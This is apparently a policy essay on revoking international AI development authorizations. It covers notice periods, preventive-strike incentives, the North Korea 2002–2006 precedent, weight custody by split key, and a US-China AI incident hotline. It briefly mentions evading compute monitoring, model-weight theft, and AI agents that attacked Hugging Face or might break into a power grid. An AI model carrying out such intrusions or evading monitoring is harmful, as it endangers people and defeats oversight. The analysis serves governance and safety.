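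Running a model also takes far less hardware than training it. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, which take up about 671 gigabytes at one byte each. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, so a model of that size could run on a cluster small enough to escape monitoring under the MIRI draft. Sixteen chips would support only a modest number of copies, and the most advanced models may be larger, but a few copies could be enough to design a weapon. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it is much easier to check whether someone is training a new model than whether an existing one is doing dangerous work. Aarne and Petrie note that an attacker might need to compromise only one protected device to extract a powerful model.

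A's researchers also keep what they have learned. Suppose they find methods that need only a third of the computation for the same result. If revocation puts A back under the limit that applies to everyone else, a run at that limit would achieve what once took three times as much computation. The old cap would therefore allow more danger than it did before, and the parties might have to set A's new cap at a third of the old one. A would object that this punishes it for good research, particularly if it had broken no rule.

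A's lead is the hardest gain to reverse. B originally threatened A's project to prevent A from building a model that B could not match. If A has already built one, an attack on the datacenter comes too late to prevent this, though it could still limit how many copies A can run and delay the next model. A may also have used the model to strengthen its army or network defences, so B's restored threat could be weaker than the one it gave up.

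The parties could limit some of these gains in advance. They could encrypt the weights and split the decryption key among themselves, so that A could run the model only at monitored sites and could not open a stolen or hidden copy. This would work only if A had never made an unencrypted copy, so inspectors would have to check for one from the first day of training. The parties could also share A's results during the project, as in the negotiated benefit-sharing that Hendrycks and colleagues imagine. Sharing would narrow A's lead, but it would also give B and C the knowledge to build the same dangerous model.

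Inspectors should therefore test the model at fixed points during training and halt the run at the first sign of a dangerous ability. A would have an unfinished model, which may be less dangerous than the one it planned to build. If inspectors tested the model only after training, revocation could stop A from building the next model, but A would still have the finished one.

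## When revocation itself provokes a crisis

Revocation cannot take a finished model away from State A, so a lot depends on what happens between the announcement and the day it takes effect. From the moment State B gives notice, A knows how long its protection will last, and B knows that A could use the time to finish. The announcement might then lead to a rushed project and an attack on it, which are the two things the authorization was meant to prevent. The argument has four steps:

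1. Revocation removes A's main reason for restraint, since A will lose its protection however it behaves during the notice period.
2. It often ends inspection, so B can no longer see what A is doing.
3. Each side expects the other to move first.
4. Each side therefore gains by hurrying.

A would still have some reasons to be careful, since it might fear losing control of its own model and would still be subject to the limits that apply to every other project. But its incentives could change a great deal. Suppose A has a 5% chance of finishing in any month if it works carefully, and 10% if it cuts safety testing. With three years of protection left, cutting the tests raises its chance of finishing in time from 84% to 98%. With four months left, cutting them nearly doubles the chance, from 19% to 34%. Under the ladder of penalties proposed earlier, A's declared sites would usually be idle by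 this point, and the danger is that A restarts them or continues at a hidden one.

Revocation brings back threats of sabotage, and the loss of inspection may leave the state making them unable to monitor the project it threatens. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, worry that a regime based on such threats stays stable only while states can see into each other's projects, and they rate its risk of war as high. MIRI notes that deep uncertainty could make governments cautious, but could equally lead them to assume the worst and act first.

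### Why neither side can promise to wait

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) examines why two governments that would both lose from a fight may fail to find a deal they both prefer. Each side may have private information about its strength and resolve, and reasons to lie about it. Or they may face a *commitment problem*, in which both can see a deal that is better than fighting but cannot trust each other to keep it. Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers who would each most like to kill the other by stealth, but would rather live in peace than risk a gunfight. Without a sheriff, they may not get peace. Fearon stresses that commitment problems can arise even between states that know each other's motives perfectly.

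Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, finds that several kinds of commitment problem share one mechanism, a large and rapid shift in power. A hypothetical example shows why the speed matters. Suppose A and B are disputing something worth 1 a year for ten years, and a war would destroy 20% of its value. If B has an even chance of winning, fighting now is worth 4 to B. If B waits a year, A can give it at most 1 for that year. After that, A need only offer what B could get by fighting then.

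If B's chance of winning has slipped to 45%, fighting for the remaining nine years is worth 3.24. Waiting can therefore bring B as much as 4.24, and a peaceful deal is possible. If B's chance has fallen to 10%, waiting brings it at most 1.72, so B does better by fighting at once. A would like to promise B a larger share of the later years, but as Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* explains, both states know that such a guarantee would be worthless once the rising state was dominant.

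An AI project close to completion could shift power extremely quickly. The LessWrong essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's theory to this case and concludes that commitment problems add significantly to the risk of a pre-emptive war before one state reaches superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja partly agree, since they think a country with a weak AI programme of its own, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their best models. But they attribute this danger to the race for superintelligence rather than to threats of sabotage, and argue that clear threats make the race less volatile.

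Fear that the other side will strike first can have the same effect as fear of the finished model. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007), citing Powell, explain that a state that lets its opponent strike first faces the equivalent of a large, rapid loss of power. A might expect B to attack on the day its pledge ends, and so start moving its own chips to secret sites in the last weeks of the notice period. B would see that as preparation for a final sprint.

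### When B would strike

Suppose B would lose 100 if A finished during the notice period, and let *q* be the probability that A does so if B waits. A strike would cut that probability to 0.3*q*, but B would lose 15 to retaliation and diplomatic damage. B expects to lose 100*q* if it waits and 15 + 30*q* if it strikes. Striking is therefore better for B when 70*q* exceeds 15, that is, when *q* exceeds about 21%.

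The table uses the same monthly chances of finishing as before, 5% for careful work and 10% for hurried work.

| Notice period | *q* if A works carefully | *q* if A hurries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 5% | 10% |
| 2 months | 10% | 19% |
| 4 months | 19% | 34% |
| 6 months | 26% | 47% |
| 12 months | 46% | 72% |

B waits when the notice period is two months and strikes when it is six, however fast A works. When it is four months, B's choice depends on how it expects A to work. If B expects A to work carefully, it waits, which lets A work carefully. If B expects A to hurry, it strikes, and A has good reason to hurry if it foresees the strike. The same notice period can therefore end peacefully or violently even if neither side's goals change.

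A longer notice period gives talks more time to succeed, but it also gives A more time to finish. Suppose A hurries, and in each month that it doesn't finish, talks have a 15% chance of settling the dispute. If B holds off, two months' notice gives a 24% chance of a settlement and an 18% chance that A finishes first. Four months' notice raises these chances to 38% and 28%, and 28% is above the level at which B would strike. B might then attack at the start, before the talks have a chance to work.

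The 21% threshold depends heavily on the assumed numbers. If a strike cost B 40, which is still modest for an attack on a nuclear power, B would wait until *q* passed 57%. If sabotage mostly just delays a project, as MIRI suspects, a strike might cut the probability only to 0.7*q*, and the threshold would be 50% even at a cost of 15. But a government that expected a finished superintelligence to kill everyone would put its loss far above 100. At a loss of 1,000, the threshold drops to about 2%, and even one month's notice would be too long unless A's machines were off.

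### North Korea, 2002–2006

The closest historical case began with the Agreed Framework of October 1994. North Korea froze its plutonium programme at Yongbyon and let the IAEA monitor the freeze. In return, the United States promised to arrange the supply of two power reactors and, until the first was finished, 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year. It also promised formal assurances that it would not threaten or use nuclear weapons against North Korea. An AI authorization would permit a programme rather than stop one, but it would also exchange benefits and some safety for restraint and inspection.

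In early October 2002, the American envoy James Kelly told officials in Pyongyang that the United States knew about a secret programme to enrich uranium, a second route to a bomb. The Americans said the officials admitted it, but North Korea later denied that they had. On 14 November, the international consortium that supplied the oil decided to stop deliveries from December. North Korea announced on 12 December that it would lift the freeze, and by the end of the month it had removed the seals, disabled the cameras and expelled the inspectors.

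On 10 January 2003, North Korea announced that it was leaving the NPT. The treaty requires three months' notice, but North Korea claimed to need only one more day, because it had suspended its 1993 notice a day before the withdrawal took effect. (An AI authorization should state that time served under a cancelled notice does not count towards a later one.) North Korea restarted its reactor in February, and later said it had extracted the plutonium from the 8,000 spent fuel rods that inspectors had been monitoring. It carried out its first nuclear test on 9 October 2006.

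The first half of the escalation argument fits these events well. Once the oil stopped, North Korea dropped its restraint on plutonium, and the inspectors were gone within seven weeks. But the United States did not strike. It was preparing to invade Iraq, and North Korean artillery could reach Seoul, so the harm from an attack would have been far greater than 15 on the scale above.

People who supported ending the deal, however, argue that North Korea had already broken it, so revocation only exposed a weapons programme that was under way. The evidence on enrichment mostly supports them. Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, later wrote that the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan had supplied North Korea with nearly two dozen centrifuges. In 2007 an American intelligence official told the Senate that confidence in the programme's existence was only moderate. But in 2010 North Korea showed Siegfried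 Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos laboratory, a hall that it said held 2,000 centrifuges.

North Korea's fuel rods stayed under seal for eight years, until the oil shipments stopped, and specialists generally believe that the device it tested in 2006 used plutonium. North Korea might have carried out a test anyway, since American intelligence thought it could have separated enough plutonium for one or two bombs before 1994. The rods probably gave it enough for several more. The United States and its partners gave up a working restraint on plutonium to punish a breach involving uranium. A smaller penalty, such as delaying the reactors, might have kept the inspectors in place, though North Korea's intentions are too unclear to be sure.

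Some American officials wanted the Agreed Framework with North Korea to end. John Bolton, then a senior State Department arms control official, wrote in his 2007 memoir that intelligence about North Korea's uranium enrichment was the hammer he had been looking for to shatter the agreement. A government that wants a deal to end has little reason to plan for what happens after revocation. North Korea went on to leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but that outcome is not inevitable. Iran threatened to leave the treaty when snapback began in 2025, and then stayed.

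### If B never carries out the threat

After studying North Korea, B might decide never to revoke an authorization. That would also be dangerous, because a threat that B never carries out will stop deterring A. Suppose A would gain 50 from a hidden datacenter and lose 100 if B revoked, and inspectors would have an 81% chance of finding it. If A is certain that B would then revoke, it expects to lose 81 and stays honest. If A thinks there is only a 50% chance that B would revoke, it expects to lose 40.5, and cheating pays. To be deterred, A must believe there is at least a 62% chance that B would revoke.

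B's fear of a crisis could also encourage A to rush. If B is least willing to revoke when A is about to finish, A has a reason to reach that point quickly, long before anyone gives notice.

Other states will also be watching. Fearon describes how a leader may choose a costly war because a concession would make other countries think he always gives way, and he notes that people sometimes explain the American interventions in Korea and Vietnam this way. Hendrycks and Khoja think early escalation is useful even when all other communication has failed, because the rival learns from it that it has crossed a line. But political scientists disagree about how much reputation matters. In *Calculating Credibility* (2005), Daryl Press studied crises over Czechoslovakia, Berlin and Cuba, and found that leaders judged an opponent's threats mainly by its power and interests at the time, and paid little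 attention to whether it had backed down before. If he is right, B could let one breach pass without losing much credibility in other disputes. The loss would probably be larger within the same authorization, because A would be judging the same government, the same clause and much the same interests.

This is a good objection to a policy of avoiding every crisis, but not to making revocation safer, because B is more likely to carry out a threat that won't start a war. If safer terms raised the chance of B acting from 50% to 80%, A's expected loss from cheating would rise from 40.5 to about 65, and A would stay honest. The terms would have to make revocation less dangerous without greatly reducing A's loss from it.

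### Provisions that lower the danger

The authorization could oblige A to keep inspectors at its declared sites after the permission ends. In return, B would promise not to attack a site while inspectors lived there and the machines were idle. B could then see whether A was hurrying, and would not have to act on its worst guess. However, A would keep part of its protection despite having just committed a grave breach, and it could use the inspectors as shields. A would still be able to expel them, as North Korea did, but an expulsion would at least give B a clear warning.

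Under **a verified standstill**, A would stop all training when B gave notice, and the parties would take joint custody of the weights, using the split key proposed earlier. If this cut A's chance of finishing to 1% a month, B could wait two years before *q* reached 21%, which is plenty of time for talks. The form of custody matters, and a split key would be harder to get around than a seal. North Korea's fuel rods were under seal, but they stayed at Yongbyon, and the plan was to ship them abroad only after key parts of the first new reactor arrived, so North Korea still had the rods when the inspectors left.

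A standstill would put A at a serious disadvantage, because its model would become outdated while its competitors caught up. B might prolong the talks for that reason. The standstill therefore needs an end date, and B's own training should stay limited, as it is during a suspension. Without these terms, A will probably refuse to sign.

A hurries partly because it does not expect another chance. The text could promise that a new authorization will be considered once A has declared its hidden sites, given up the chips in them and passed a year of inspections. North Korea had no such prospect in the winter of 2002, because the Bush administration refused to negotiate until North Korea had dismantled its enrichment programme. Keeping its plutonium frozen would therefore have gained it nothing. With a route back, A might come to see revocation as a year's delay and decide that cheating is worth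 it. Starting A again on a lower compute cap would make cheating less attractive.

A government can back down more easily if the threat against it was private. Kelly delivered his warning privately, but the United States made the accusation public less than two weeks later. Fearon identifies a deeper problem with warnings that carry no consequences for the state making them. That state will say whatever makes its opponent concede the most, so the opponent learns nothing from the warning. On 21 July 1914, Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning was sincere, but it had little effect in Berlin, where the foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

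A public threat is more believable than a private one because a leader who abandons it is damaged politically at home, but this also makes it harder to withdraw. B could get some of the advantages of both by depositing a signed complaint with the fact-finding panel. The complaint would become public after 14 days unless the panel confirmed that A had met the conditions it set. A would know that B could not quietly drop the matter, but would still have two weeks to give way in private. If A rushed, it would have about a 5% chance of finishing in that time. A might also destroy records, so B should hand over its evidence before warning A.

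### The American and Chinese incident channel

A direct line between governments is the least demanding of these precautions, and the United States and China have agreed to create one for AI after discussing the idea for three years. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that President Xi Jinping seemed serious about an emergency channel when the two sides met at Woodside, California, in 2023. At the follow-up talks in Switzerland in 2024, however, the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the American national security adviser, said that China naturally sees any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. Later that year, the two countries agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

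Interest revived in 2026, when the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed the US and Chinese governments. They held a first dialogue on AI in September as part of their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At the summit in Washington later that month, they announced a regular dialogue on risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two official statements, which are nearly identical, except that the White House's uses "super intelligence" where China's uses "AI".

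Neither statement defines an incident, and experts who spoke to VOA for *US, China plan AI incident channel* had different ideas. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into websites in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents during research from deliberate attacks, and said that anything involving nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders. Triolo added that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, or it would have nothing to pass on.

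The channel was still a plan in November. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* described the leaders as trying to bring it closer to completion at their meeting in Shenzhen, and quoted an investor who asked who would sit at each end. Before he travelled, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks aimed to set up a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. The leaders met on 19 November. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reports that the Chinese account of the meeting promised greater cooperation on AI but gave no details of the channel.

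Afterwards, Bessent emphasized a different result. He said the two presidents had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. Three days before the meeting, the United States had tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, Sky News Arabia reports.

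A channel like this could help during a notice period if, for example, an agent from A's project got into B's power grid. B would have to decide within hours whether this was the start of an attack. B could not rely on A's assurance that it was an accident, because A would say the same if the attack were deliberate. A might not know the answer either. OpenAI, for example, took nine days to link the Hugging Face attack to its own agents. A would therefore have to send evidence through the channel, such as the agent's logs, which it would be reluctant to show a rival. Triolo likewise thinks the US-China channel could remain useful in a tense period, but that its survival depends on how well it protects sensitive information.

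The other weakness of a hotline is that the other side may not answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A, B and C should agree at signing who answers the line, how many hours they have to respond, and which logs they must send. They should treat an unanswered call like a refused inspection.
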